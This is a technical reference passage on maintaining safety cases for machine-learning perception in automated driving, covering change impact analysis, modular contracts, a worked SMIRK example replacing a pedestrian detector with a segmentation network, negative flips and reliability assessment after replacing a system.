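Engineers had methods for tracing changes through a safety case long before they used machine learning for perception. Kelly and McDermid (2001), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide the work into damage and recovery. To assess the damage, the engineer recognises that something has changed, finds the matching elements in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram and follows the links to everything they may affect. To recover, the engineer chooses a repair and rebuilds the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards. If the repair damages something else, the process starts again.

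The rules for following the links explain why changing the task affects far more claims than changing a component. When a change undermines a piece of evidence, it calls into question the claim that the evidence supports, then the claim above that. When a change undermines context, such as a definition or an operating limit, it calls into question every claim stated in that context and all the claims beneath them. A new miss rate changes evidence at the bottom of the diagram. The kind of output is context for the whole perception argument, so changing it calls every claim in that argument into question.

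The rules identify potential damage, and an engineer has to decide which of it is real. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for every "no impact" decision, because a wrong one can hide the rest of the damage.

One of their examples is the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It must respond within 5 seconds. Timing analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest measured response was 2.4 seconds. If engineers later find a fault in the analysis tool, the 2.7-second claim loses its support. The argument is then weaker, but the measurements still support the 5-second limit, and the team can rerun the analysis with a corrected tool.

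The gap between 2.4 and 5 seconds is a safety margin, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs damage that would otherwise reach the claims above. Perception requirements can have a margin too. Pai's test limit on the miss rate is 0.1, while the highest tolerable true rate is 0.124. A retrained network that scores 0.11 fails the test requirement, but the test's tolerance is 0.012, so the true rate is very probably no higher than 0.122. The limit on missed signs then still holds if misses are independent.

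### Modules and contracts

A team can also build the safety case so that the effects of a change stop at known boundaries. *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) proposes this for aircraft computers that run many programs on shared hardware. Each module of the safety case lists the claims it supports, its evidence, its assumptions and what it needs from other modules. A contract between modules records which claims support which, and the assumptions they share. The team can then replace everything inside a module, as long as the new contents still meet the contract. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues) later refined the idea after an industrial case study in avionics.

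A contract's wording determines how much can change before the contract no longer holds. Bate and Kelly advise referring to the property a module achieves and leaving out the method. For pedestrian braking, a contract that requires identifying people on the crossing from 50 metres away could still hold after a move from boxes to pixel labels, but one that requires meeting the 10% rule for boxes could not.

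The shared assumptions need as much care as the promises. Bate and Kelly warn that evidence in one module may depend on two things being independent when another module shows that they are not. The stopped-car calculation, for example, assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. If this assumption appears only in a spreadsheet and not in the contract, a team that changes the detector may not know to test it, and the new detector can meet every written promise and still invalidate the crash limit.

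Bate and Kelly also caution that dividing a safety argument into modules does not make the system's behaviour modular. Safety is a property of the whole system, so the safety case needs separate arguments about how the parts interact.

### What the tools miss

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reviews 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that describe 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date. Fifteen of the approaches identify only the elements that a change affects directly. Most overestimate the impact of a change. Only two quantify it, and one of those works only with hardware failure rates.

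None of the 26 handles a change in assumptions about the system's surroundings. When such an assumption changes, an engineer has to check by hand every argument that depends on it. This is a serious gap for perception, because a new city or season can undermine a claim even if the software stays the same.

### Changes to the input

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same lead author, addresses part of that gap. Its method starts from a change in the component's input space, the range of inputs it may receive. The method traces the effect on datasets and performance requirements, in words and numbers, and recommends what the safety engineer should do. Cârlan and colleagues built it into a modelling tool called FASTEN and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector.

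The SMIRK braking system shows where this would help. Suppose a team adds dusk to its ODD, which covers only clear daylight. The claim that the training and test data cover the ODD is then false, because none of the images show dusk. The claim that SMIRK misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres is in doubt for the new part of the ODD, while the daylight results are still valid for daylight. The team would need images of dusk and a separate miss rate for them. (This example is an illustration and does not come from Cârlan and colleagues.)

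The method suits the second of the five changes. It focuses on arguments that the data is sufficient, and *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes the procedure as specific to one argument template for machine-learning components. A team that replaces bounding boxes with pixel labels may leave the input space unchanged, so an analysis that starts from the input would have no change to trace.

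### Evidence that a team can search

Cheng and colleagues take a broader approach. Their example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory and uses a camera to brake for obstacles. Corridors, speeds and equipment differ between factories, so a safety argument that holds in one may fail in another.

One method turns each piece of evidence or assumption into a measurement or a logical formula, tags it and stores it in a database linked to the GSN diagram. For example, one claim is that false detections waste time but do not endanger anyone. Its formula requires that if the vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance and the factory vehicle stops for an object that isn't there, the gap between them stays above zero until the factory vehicle has stopped. The claim's tags include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". If a new factory uses heavier trucks,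 an engineer can search for "rear-agent" and find this claim among hundreds.

Cheng and colleagues then sort changes by the work they cause. In the simplest case, all the evidence remains valid and the team only updates the stored values, perhaps repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. In a harder case, some evidence fails but the team can restore it, for example by collecting more data. In the hardest case, such as replacing detection with segmentation, the structure of the argument no longer fits and people have to rewrite it.

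As printed, the formula includes the safe following distance as a condition. If trucks in the new factory follow too closely, that condition is false, so the formula remains true even though the claim that false detections are harmless no longer holds. The team should therefore record the following distance as a separate assumption and test it directly.

A formula also includes only the effects that somebody wrote into it. Cheng and colleagues conclude from their braking formula that a higher frame rate does no harm, because it just shortens the distance the vehicle travels. But in the stopped-car system, whose tracker counts missed frames, doubling the frame rate made the dangerous pattern 11 times as likely.

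When the task changes, the main weakness of searching the safety case is that the search can find only existing claims. A search for "detection" would list every claim that depends on boxes. It would not reveal that a segmentation network can merge two pedestrians into one patch, because there is no reason to include that failure in a detector's safety case. The team has to run a new hazard analysis to find the claims it must add.

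Cheng and colleagues built a prototype, but they did not measure how many affected claims it finds or how much time it saves. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) labels each reopened claim with the estimated effort of producing its evidence again, so that a team can automate the easy repairs and assign people to the difficult ones. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists principled rules for how evidence should change over time as a research need.

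### When there is no perception output left

The old argument measured errors at a point between the camera and the brakes. An end-to-end model has no defined correct output there, so nobody can say that a particular frame contains a missed pedestrian. In ISCaP's terms, the misperception rate and the crash rate merge into one quantity, the share of approaches in which the car behaves dangerously. The team can measure that share only by running complete approaches, and for the stopped car it needs about 30,000 independent ones without a failure.

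Some end-to-end models also output bounding boxes, for training or for display. Those boxes are evidence about safety only if the team can show that the car's actions depend on them.

The evidence published so far does not fill the gap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, reports that most of this evidence is benchmark results and that formal guarantees are much less developed. According to the review, practical systems are likely to need separate mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner. If one of these is an emergency brake with its own detector, the old perception argument may still hold for that brake, but it would no longer cover the rest of the driving.

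Analysts have begun to look for hazards elsewhere in such systems. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the car in operation to the whole life of an end-to-end model, including data preparation and training. In a case study of a highway driving function, it traced hazards to data quality, network design and training objectives. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) offers a safety-case template with explicit counterarguments and applies it to the development of an end-to-end system.

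A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions along with a written explanation. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, point out that taking instructions creates new hazards, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse or overtake when it isn't safe. They propose two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

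The hazard analysis covers what a dangerous instruction could cause in nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes and reversing. It also includes "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction, because an ordinary hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong. The same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so the argument needs a label for each instruction in its context.

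Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. They require it to accept safe instructions partly because refusing them would incur penalty points in the simulator, which is a weak basis for a safety claim on a real road.

The patterns do little to replace the lost perception claims. SimLingo's safety case includes perception only as the goal that the model can process camera information properly, which specifies no distance, error pattern or limit. Yu and colleagues leave perception inconsistencies and ambiguous or hostile instructions to future work, but rejecting a dangerous instruction depends on perception. If a passenger says "drive on" at an occupied crossing, the system can reject the instruction for the right reason only if it has detected the person in front of the car.

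## Worked example: replacing a pedestrian detector with a segmentation network

The SMIRK braking system suits a worked example because its safety case is public and its operational design domain (ODD) is small. Suppose the team replaces SMIRK's YOLOv5 detector with a semantic segmentation network that labels each pixel "pedestrian" or "other", and keeps the radar, camera, brakes and ODD unchanged. We devised this replacement for this reference and did not train or test the network, so the example can show how the replacement affects the safety argument but not how well the network would perform.

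The detector gives SMIRK a "true" or "false" answer about the object on the radar, as Borg and colleagues explain. Its bounding box marks the part of the image that the anomaly detector checks, and testers compare the box with the pedestrian's true position. A segmentation network outputs pixel labels instead, so extra software has to derive the answer, the box and the position from them. The safety case has to cover that software as part of the component.

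### The claims, one by one

In the table, "stands" means the team can keep a claim and its reasoning. "Stands after a check" means the wording still fits but the team has to confirm a particular fact. "Needs rewording" means the claim still has a purpose but depends on boxes, and "needs a new argument" means the claim has lost its support. The verdicts don't cover the measured results, which the team has to replace in any case.

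| Claim in SMIRK's safety case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Stands | It concerns the car's behaviour |
| The hazards are a missed pedestrian and ghost braking | Stands | Both are things the car does |
| The ODD is a rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian | Stands | It concerns the road |
| The component recognises pedestrians once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds | Stands | The radar and the time limit stay the same |
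| It finds 93% of pedestrians within 80 m, misses at most 7% within 50 m, and rarely misses two images in five | Needs rewording | "Found" has no meaning yet for pixels |
| It produces at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images | Needs rewording | A false box becomes a false "true" |
| It places pedestrians within 50 cm | Needs rewording | A patch of pixels has no box centre |
| It processes ten images a second | Stands after a check | The team has to time the new network |
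| It works throughout the ODD and for any upright pose, size and appearance | Stands after a check | Small or thin figures may be a new weak point |
| It rejects objects unlike the training data | Needs a new argument | The anomaly detector works on the contents of a detector's box |
| The images show the right roads, people and distances | Stands | The scenes stay the same |
| The data includes suitable negative examples | Stands after a check | The network may confuse different objects with people |
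| Each box contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large | Needs rewording | Masks need their own accuracy rule |
| The type of model and its settings suit the task | Needs a new argument | The recorded reasons concern YOLOv5 |
| The testers were independent of the developers | Stands after a check | It depends on who tests the new network |
| The model meets its requirements on the verification data | Needs a new argument | The old results concern boxes |
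| The simulated driving scenarios cover the ODD | Stands | They vary the people and the car |
| The complete system brakes correctly in those scenarios | Needs a new argument | The team has to run them again |
| The rest of the system copes with the component's expected errors | Needs a new argument | The error log covers a detector's errors |

Both hazards remain, and their ratings stay the same because the new network does not change what the driver can do about either hazard.

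The distances in the requirements are still justified too. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so the network has to recognise people at about 80 metres whatever form its output takes. *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving* (Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues, 2021) supports the 50-metre limit. It uses braking distances from 50 km/h of 12.5 metres in an emergency and 25 metres in normal driving. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the figures for 70 km/h are 24.5 and 49 metres. Beyond about 50 metres, a car that misses a pedestrian in one image still has room to brake normally if it finds them in the next few.

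### Turning pixels into a verdict

The simplest rule groups touching "pedestrian" pixels into patches. It returns "true" if a patch at the object's radar location contains at least a minimum number of pixels. That number determines which people the car misses and which false patches make it brake.

The number of pixels a person covers is

N = S f² / Z²

where S is the visible area of the body in square metres, f the focal length in pixels (908 for SMIRK's camera) and Z the distance in metres. An adult at 80 metres fits into a rectangle of about 120 pixels but does not fill it. If the body's visible area is 0.5 m² for an adult and 0.25 m² for a child, they cover 64 and 32 pixels. Suppose the network labels 60% of a person's pixels correctly, all in one patch. The child's patch then has only 19 pixels.

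| Minimum patch | Adult found up to | Child found up to | Smallest square ghost at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 111 m | 79 m | 5 cm wide |
| 50 pixels | 70 m | 50 m | 8 cm wide |
| 100 pixels | 50 m | 35 m | 11 cm wide |
| 200 pixels | 35 m | 25 m | 16 cm wide |

With a minimum of 20 pixels, the system detects the child at almost the full range, but it filters out few false detections close to the car. At 10 metres, a false patch 5 centimetres wide on a traffic cone could trigger full braking. A minimum of 200 pixels prevents that, but the system then misses every adult beyond 35 metres.

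A better rule sets a minimum physical area and converts it into pixels using the distance measured by the radar. Cheng and colleagues choose their smallest error window on the same principle. If the minimum is 0.125 m², half the area of the child's visible body, a patch needs 1,031 pixels at 10 metres, 41 at 50 metres and 16 at 80 metres. At any distance, a square ghost has to be at least 35 centimetres wide to meet the minimum.

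The team still has to balance misses against ghosts. With a minimum of 0.125 m², the network has to label half of the child's body correctly. Halving the minimum reduces this to a quarter of the body, but at 80 metres a patch of 8 wrong pixels would then count as a person. Raising the minimum to 0.2 m² excludes ghosts less than 45 centimetres wide, but the network then has to label 80% of the child's body correctly.

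Distant people are the hardest case for both the network and the rule. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues tested a segmentation network on simulated street scenes with pedestrians 2 to 120 metres away. The overlap between predicted and true pedestrian pixels fell roughly linearly with distance. The assumed 60% may therefore be too high at 80 metres, and the team should measure it there before fixing the minimum area.

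An area rule has other weaknesses that the hazard analysis should list:

- The network may split a person. If the child's 19 correct pixels form patches of 11 and 8, both fall below the minimum of 16. Joining patches that are a pixel apart would fix this, but it would also join scattered wrong pixels into a ghost.
- A person may be only partly in view. At 10 metres, the rule ignores an adult who steps into the picture until the network has labelled a quarter of the body. SMIRK's detector was already weak at the image edge, so patches that touch the edge may need a lower minimum.
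- Some ghosts are as large as people. Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *PCICF*, report that a YOLO detector mistook a person printed on a tram's billboard for a pedestrian. A segmentation network could make the same mistake, and no minimum area that still admits real people would remove it.

The rule could also require a patch in two successive images. This would remove ghosts that appear in only one image, but it would delay braking by a tenth of a second, or 1.9 metres of travel at 70 km/h. It would also make intermittent misses more harmful.

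### Deciding what counts as found

The car applies the area rule without data on the pedestrian's true position. Testers have that data, so they need a separate scoring rule to decide whether each result was correct.

Brüggemann and colleagues count a pedestrian as found if the overlap between the predicted patch and the person's true mask exceeds a chosen threshold. They measure overlap with a "fair" version of intersection over union (IoU), which doesn't lower a patch's score for also covering a second person. In their illustration, a patch covers two people, and its overlap with one of them is 0.50 by ordinary IoU and 0.99 by fair IoU.

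An overlap threshold is useful for comparing networks, but it is poorly suited to SMIRK's braking decision. On SMIRK's internal test data, all 13 false positives within 80 metres that remained after the anomaly check were detections of real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes.

For SMIRK, a hit should therefore mean that the verdict is "true" and the accepted patch touches the real person. A huge patch could also touch the person by chance, but the limit on position would catch most such cases. The reworded requirements might be:

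1. Within 80 metres, the verdict is a hit in at least 93% of images that show a pedestrian.
2. Within 50 metres, it is a miss in at most 7% of those images.
3. In 99% of sequences of five images, the component misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
4. Where there is another object and no pedestrian, the verdict is "true" in no more than a stated share of images.
5. The horizontal centre of the accepted patch, converted to metres with the radar's distance, is within 50 centimetres of the person's true centre.

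The first requirement also corrects the old calculation, which divided by all images, including those without pedestrians. The fourth requirement needs a new limit for a similar reason. Of the 158,066 verification images within 80 metres, only about 5,900 show no pedestrian. The old limit of 0.1 false positives per 100 images allows 158 in total, so the component could misclassify 2.7% of the other objects as pedestrians and still pass. The team has to decide whether that is acceptable and justify its decision.

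The position limit allows an error of 45 pixels at 10 metres but fewer than 6 at 80 metres. If the network finds only the left half of an adult who is 50 centimetres wide, the centre of the patch moves by about 12 centimetres, which is well within the limit. If the patch spreads from the person onto a nearby bush, the error could exceed the limit.

Testers should also record why the network missed someone. For networks with two easily confused object classes, *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) separates object pixels that the network assigns to the other object class from those it labels as background. If SMIRK's network had a third class for cubes, cones and similar shapes, the team could tell whether it had labelled a missed construction worker as a shape or as background. More varied clothing in the training images might help with the first problem, and higher resolution with the second.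 This breakdown covers only pixels that belong to real objects, so the team would have to count false detections on empty road separately.

However, the third class would be hard to train because the only shape in SMIRK's development data is a cylinder, which appears in 0.23% of the images. A network trained on this data might learn to recognise grey cylinders and little else.

### Relabelling the images

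For every camera image, SMIRK's simulator saved a second image that marks the pedestrian's pixels, and a script converted these masks into bounding boxes for YOLOv5. The team can train a segmentation network on the masks directly, so relabelling takes little more than changing the file format and checking some samples.

SMIRK has 20 data requirements. Seventeen concern what the images show, such as people at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle and at speeds up to 15 km/h. These still apply, although two need checking. One requires examples of the effects of known system failures, and the list of failures may change with the network. The other requires negative examples. For a segmentation network, every pixel outside the pedestrian is a negative example, but nearly all of these pixels show the same empty landscape.

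Of the remaining three requirements, the one that every pedestrian has a correct label still applies, and the two about boxes need mask equivalents. The requirement that a box include the whole person becomes one that the mask include every visible part. This changes little in practice, because the script drew SMIRK's boxes around visible pixels.

The 10% rule is harder to apply to masks. An adult at 80 metres is about 6 pixels wide, so 10% of that width is less than one pixel. A mask that extends one pixel too far on every side would turn a rectangle of 6 × 20 pixels into one of 8 × 22, which has 47% more area. Training on such masks could teach the network to draw people too large, which would make the minimum area too easy to reach. The team can require masks for simulated images to match the simulator's marks exactly, but hand-drawn masks would need a limit in pixels and a separate check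 on distant people.

Masks also reduce the effect of small labelling errors. The stray pixel that probably enlarged one of SMIRK's true boxes would add only one pixel to a mask's area.

The existing labels cover only the moving objects, according to *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, a page by AI Sweden, the non-profit organisation that hosts the images. A network trained on this data can separate people from everything else, but it can't learn where the road ends. A team that wants segmentation because its planner needs the outline of the free road would have to generate new labels. This might take little work if the simulator can also label the road, because the team can reproduce the scenes with the scripts.

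### The hazard that a one-person road hides

Semantic segmentation can merge two people into one patch, but this cannot happen in SMIRK's ODD, which never includes more than one person. A hazard analysis limited to that ODD can correctly leave merging out. If the team later extends the ODD to include groups, merging becomes a hazard even though the network has not changed.

It would not be rare. In videos of real pedestrians crossing in front of a car, Gu and colleagues list 19 sequences of people following one another across the road. In eight of them, they noted people merging or splitting as seen from the car.

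Merging two people into one patch does not in itself stop SMIRK from braking, because the verdict is still "true". The problems arise in other parts of the safety case.

| Claim | What changes when the ODD allows groups | Does instance segmentation repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Braking goal and hazards | Nothing | No repair needed |
| ODD and hazard analysis | The team has to analyse merged, split and hidden people | No, and it can split one person into two |
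| One pedestrian per image in the data | The rule falls, and the team needs images of groups | No, and each person needs a separate mask |
| Limits on misses | A patch on one person can hide a miss of their neighbour | Yes, if testers score each person separately |
| Limit on false positives | A person on the verge can supply a "true" for a cone in the lane | Only in part, because the software still has to match each mask to the radar's object |
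| Position within 50 cm | The centre of a merged patch lies between people | Yes, when the network separates them correctly |
| Rejection of unfamiliar objects | The anomaly check may receive two people in one crop | In part, because one person may still cover another |

The position requirement allows an error of at most 50 centimetres, which limits how many people can share one patch. If people half a metre wide stand shoulder to shoulder, the centre of their shared patch is 25 centimetres from the centre of each person in a pair, and 50 centimetres from the centre of each outer person in a row of three. In a row of four, the error for the outer people is 75 centimetres, so the component violates the requirement even if every pixel label is correct.

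Groups can also inflate test results. Two children standing side by side at 80 metres form a patch of about 39 correct pixels, compared with 19 for one child, so a test set full of groups would overstate how well the component finds a child walking alone. The fair IoU adds to the problem because it gives full credit for a merged patch. Testers should report results for single people separately and count merges as a separate type of error.

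The anomaly check creates the most serious risk. It was trained on pictures of single people, so it may reject a crop that contains two. If it does, SMIRK ignores the object for the rest of the approach. Borg and colleagues justify this policy by the fact that each scenario contains only one object, which is no longer true when pedestrians appear in groups.

Instance segmentation would therefore restore the claims that depend on telling people apart, but not those about unfamiliar objects, distant people or the match with the radar. It could also reintroduce a detector's tendency to discard the detection of one of two overlapping people. For SMIRK's present images, it would need no new labels, because the mask of the only pedestrian is already an instance mask.

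Images of groups are harder to obtain. Gu and colleagues extended SMIRK's data with MoreSMIRK, which contains 104 simulated sequences of 100 images each, with up to three people crossing from each side. It has three drawbacks for this purpose:

- The people in each group keep a clear distance from one another, so the sequences do not show people walking shoulder to shoulder, which is when merging matters most.
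- The labels are semantic. In the 96 sequences with people crossing from both sides, walkers have to pass one another, and the labels do not show which pixels belong to whom.
- The images are 640 pixels wide and SMIRK's camera produces 752, so they may break the requirement that data match the car's own sensor.

Gu and colleagues showed that groups merge when YOLO boxes are used, but they did not test whether instance segmentation would solve the problem. To find out, the team would have to simulate new groups, with people side by side and partly behind one another, and save a separate mask for each person.

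### The order of work

The order matters because a team that defines a hit after seeing the test results can choose a definition that its network meets. Lyssenko and colleagues, for example, found a detection threshold at which their network detected every pedestrian within a given distance. But they found it on the same test set, so the result does not show that the threshold would work on new images.

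1. Write down which software uses the output and whether the ODD will ever include groups.
2. Repeat the hazard analysis for pixel labels and for the rule that turns them into a verdict.
3. Define hits, misses, ghosts and position, and set the limits.
4. Convert the labels and inspect a sample, especially of distant people and of people at the image edge.
5. Score the old detector with the new definitions. The old results used overlapping boxes, so they are no fair baseline. Masks can also help to explain a detector's errors: Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, use them to sort such errors by rule.
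6. Train the network, then choose the pixel confidence threshold and the minimum area together on validation images. SMIRK's team chose its detector's threshold of 0.448 in this way to meet the limit on false positives, but it had only one setting to adjust.
7. Have independent testers run the verification data and report results by distance, by person and for people at the image edge.
8. Recheck the anomaly detector, run the simulated driving scenarios again and rewrite the affected claims.

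RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK, already publishes code with commands to generate images, train and evaluate the detector, train the anomaly detector and run the simulator. The team would have to replace the detector commands and adapt the anomaly detector's input, but could keep most of the rest.

### Findings that should stop the replacement

The team should stop if no combination of confidence threshold and minimum area meets the limits on both misses and ghosts. Relaxing one limit to meet the other would mean accepting more of a hazard that can kill, and wanting to use a different network does not justify that.

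It should also stop if the misses fall mainly on one kind of person or last for the vehicle's whole approach, even if the average miss rate is within the limit. The complete SMIRK component met its 7% limit although most of its misses were images of a single construction worker. A new network could have a better average and still have a similar weakness.

The project could also fail if the network is too slow. If it can't process ten full-size images a second, the team could shrink them, but halving the width and height would reduce the child at 80 metres from 32 pixels to 8, even before the network makes any mistakes. The team would then have to repeat the work on the minimum area, and would probably find that it could no longer meet the 80-metre requirement.

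If the team already plans to allow groups, it should keep the detector or move straight to instance segmentation. Building a safety case around semantic labels first would mean arguing many of the same claims twice.

The most likely reason to abandon the replacement is that the old detector performs just as well under the new definitions. SMIRK's braking needs only a yes-or-no detection, and nothing else in the system uses a pedestrian's outline. Unless another function needs pixel-level output, the team would have to write five new arguments and rewrite four claims without making the system safer.

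## How much earlier test results and data still count

A team that replaces a detector may hold years of test results for the old one. Those results may not count as evidence for the new model, even if it scores better on the same test.

Suppose the team runs both detectors on the same 1,000 frames, each showing one pedestrian. The old detector misses 10% of the pedestrians and the new one misses 8%.

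| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds the person | 850 frames | 50 frames |
| Old detector misses the person | 70 frames | 30 frames |

The total has improved, but in 50 of the 1,000 frames the new detector misses a person the old one found. Those 50 frames could all show the same wheelchair user as the car approaches for five seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. In that case, the old detector would have made the car brake and the new one would not.

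If the old detector misses 10% of frames and the new one misses 8%, the frames that only the new one misses could make up anywhere from 0% to 8% of the total. The team has to compare the two detectors frame by frame to find the actual share.

### Negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls an input a "negative flip" if the old model got it right and the new model gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the fraction of all inputs that are negative flips, here 50/1,000.

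Retraining alone can cause flips, where the new model gets wrong an input that the old one got right. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other turns correct answers into wrong ones on 5.2% of the images, with no overall gain in accuracy. Flips can also occur when accuracy improves greatly. Replacing AlexNet, a much older network, with ResNet-152 still caused them on about 3% of the images.

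Yan and colleagues compare models with different error rates by dividing the flip rate by (1 − old error rate) × new error rate. The divisor is the flip rate to expect if the two models' errors were independent. In the pedestrian example, the result is 0.05/(0.90 × 0.08), or 0.69. Two training runs of a smaller classifier gave 0.30, because images that were hard for one were often hard for the other. A value close to 1 suggests that the old model's known weaknesses are a poor guide to the new model's.

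Focal distillation reduces flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one classified correctly. This cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging several networks instead cut the flip rate to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many parameters. A simpler method, which just gave the images that the old model classified correctly more weight in ordinary training, raised the flip rate on a second dataset from 7.8% to 11.1%.

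According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), adding classes makes flips more likely because each new class narrows the margin by which the model separates the existing ones. In one of the paper's ImageNet tests, the updated model's error rate on images of the original classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%. Even so, 6.1% of those images flipped from right to wrong, which means that about 9.4% went from wrong to right. A team that trains its road-sign detector to recognize more signs should therefore retest it on all the old ones.

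These studies tested models that classify whole images, and the evidence for detectors is less direct. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) created variants of the detector YOLOv3 by randomly switching off parts of the network. The variants disagreed about the boxes around people in 30% to 50% of the COCO samples. This shows how much can change between closely related detectors, although a disagreement is not necessarily a negative flip, since both variants may be wrong.

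A newer detector may not score better than an older one. In *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping* (2025), YOLOv8 averaged 0.584 on a standard detection score, ahead of YOLOv11 at 0.551 and YOLOv12 at 0.515. The uncertainty was large, with an interval from 0.541 to 0.701 for the best single model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The team has to test on its own data whether the newer detector is better.

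For a detector, testers should count flips (changed test outcomes) per real person or vehicle, and separately count new ghost objects, which are detections of things that aren't there. They should also compare results test by test when the test software changes. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for learned world models, which predict how a scene will develop. Repairing a fault in the test software changed overall accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, so a check on overall accuracy would have passed both the faulty and the repaired version.

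Old failures make useful test cases, but a test set built only from them is biased in favour of the new model. Suppose the old detector missed a person in each of 100 frames, and the new one finds 70 of those people but misses people in 50 other frames where the old one found them. On a test set of the 100 old failures, the new detector looks like a great improvement because the set includes none of the 50 frames with new misses.

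### What a "no worse" claim is worth

An old record can still count for something if there is good reason to believe that the new system is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much. They make these assumptions about an old system A and a new system B:

- Both have the same requirements and operate in the same environment.
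- Each demand on the system, such as one approach to a stop sign, ends in success or failure. Failures on successive demands are independent and have a fixed probability.
- The test demands are representative of real use.
- The assessor has a stated confidence, c, that B's failure probability is no higher than A's, and some knowledge of A's.

The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits these statements and reports the worst result. If the assessor knows that A fails with probability p, the limit before any testing of B is

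expected failure probability of B ≤ 1 − c(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this gives 0.10, a hundred times the old system's 0.001. The result is this high because the assessor's 10% doubt allows for the possibility that the new system fails every time.

A few tests remove most of that pessimism. In another case, the assessor is 99% sure that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that B is no worse. The limit starts at 0.11, falls to 0.005 after ten demands without a failure and reaches 0.00104 after 1,000. But no amount of testing brings it below 0.001, because the assessor never claimed that A was better than that. A stronger claim for B requires knowing more about A.

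The table shows how many failure-free approaches the new system needs before its expected failure probability is within Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missed airport signs. It assumes that the old system has completed 999 approaches without a failure and that the assessor had no opinion about that system beforehand, so the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. The figures are new calculations using Littlewood and colleagues' formula.

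| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 6,300 |
| 99% | About 6,900 |
| 90% | About 21,000 |
| Below about 82% | No number is enough |

If the old record were ignored, about 15,000 failure-free approaches would show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. This claim differs slightly from the table's, which concerns an expected value, but a 90% belief in improvement clearly saves little or no testing. Littlewood and colleagues' own comparison has the same pattern. With a 90% belief in improvement, their method needs 100,000 demands to support a figure that an ordinary test supports with 40,394. If the improvement is certain, their method needs 100,000 demands where an ordinary test needs about 175,000.

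The result therefore depends on c, and a value for c is hard to justify. In the pedestrian example, 70 frames improved and 50 got worse. If those 120 changes were independent, an assessor who began with no preference would be about 97% confident that the new detector misses fewer frames. If the changes came in runs of ten, they would count as only seven improvements and five new failures, and the confidence would drop to about 71%. If that lower figure were applied to whole approaches, no amount of testing could reach the limit in the table.

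Littlewood and colleagues also warn that starting from the same beliefs about B as about A can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse. In the example above, this would reduce the testing needed from 6,300 approaches to about 4,000, which is too few. It ignores the possibility that an improvement may turn a system that would certainly have failed the tests into one just good enough to pass them.

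### Does the result survive a change of task?

Whether the result applies to a segmentation network depends on what the team counts as a failure. It cannot apply if a failure is "no box around the stopped car", because a segmentation network never outputs boxes. If a failure is "the car does not brake in time for the stopped car", a box detector and a segmentation network can both fail in the same sense, and the mathematics still applies.

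Even then, the team needs a new basis for c. The grounds that Littlewood and colleagues discuss include repaired bugs, a more reliable component, extra safety checks and formal analysis of both versions, but changing the kind of output is not one of these. They add that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the system less reliable, if the specification misstates what the system needs. For example, a segmentation network could have excellent pixel scores and still merge two people whom the planner needs to tell apart.

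The team could get a value for c by running both complete systems through the same simulated approaches and counting the approaches that fail only with the new system. Replaying old recordings takes less work, but a recording cannot show what the camera would have seen if the car had braked at a different moment.

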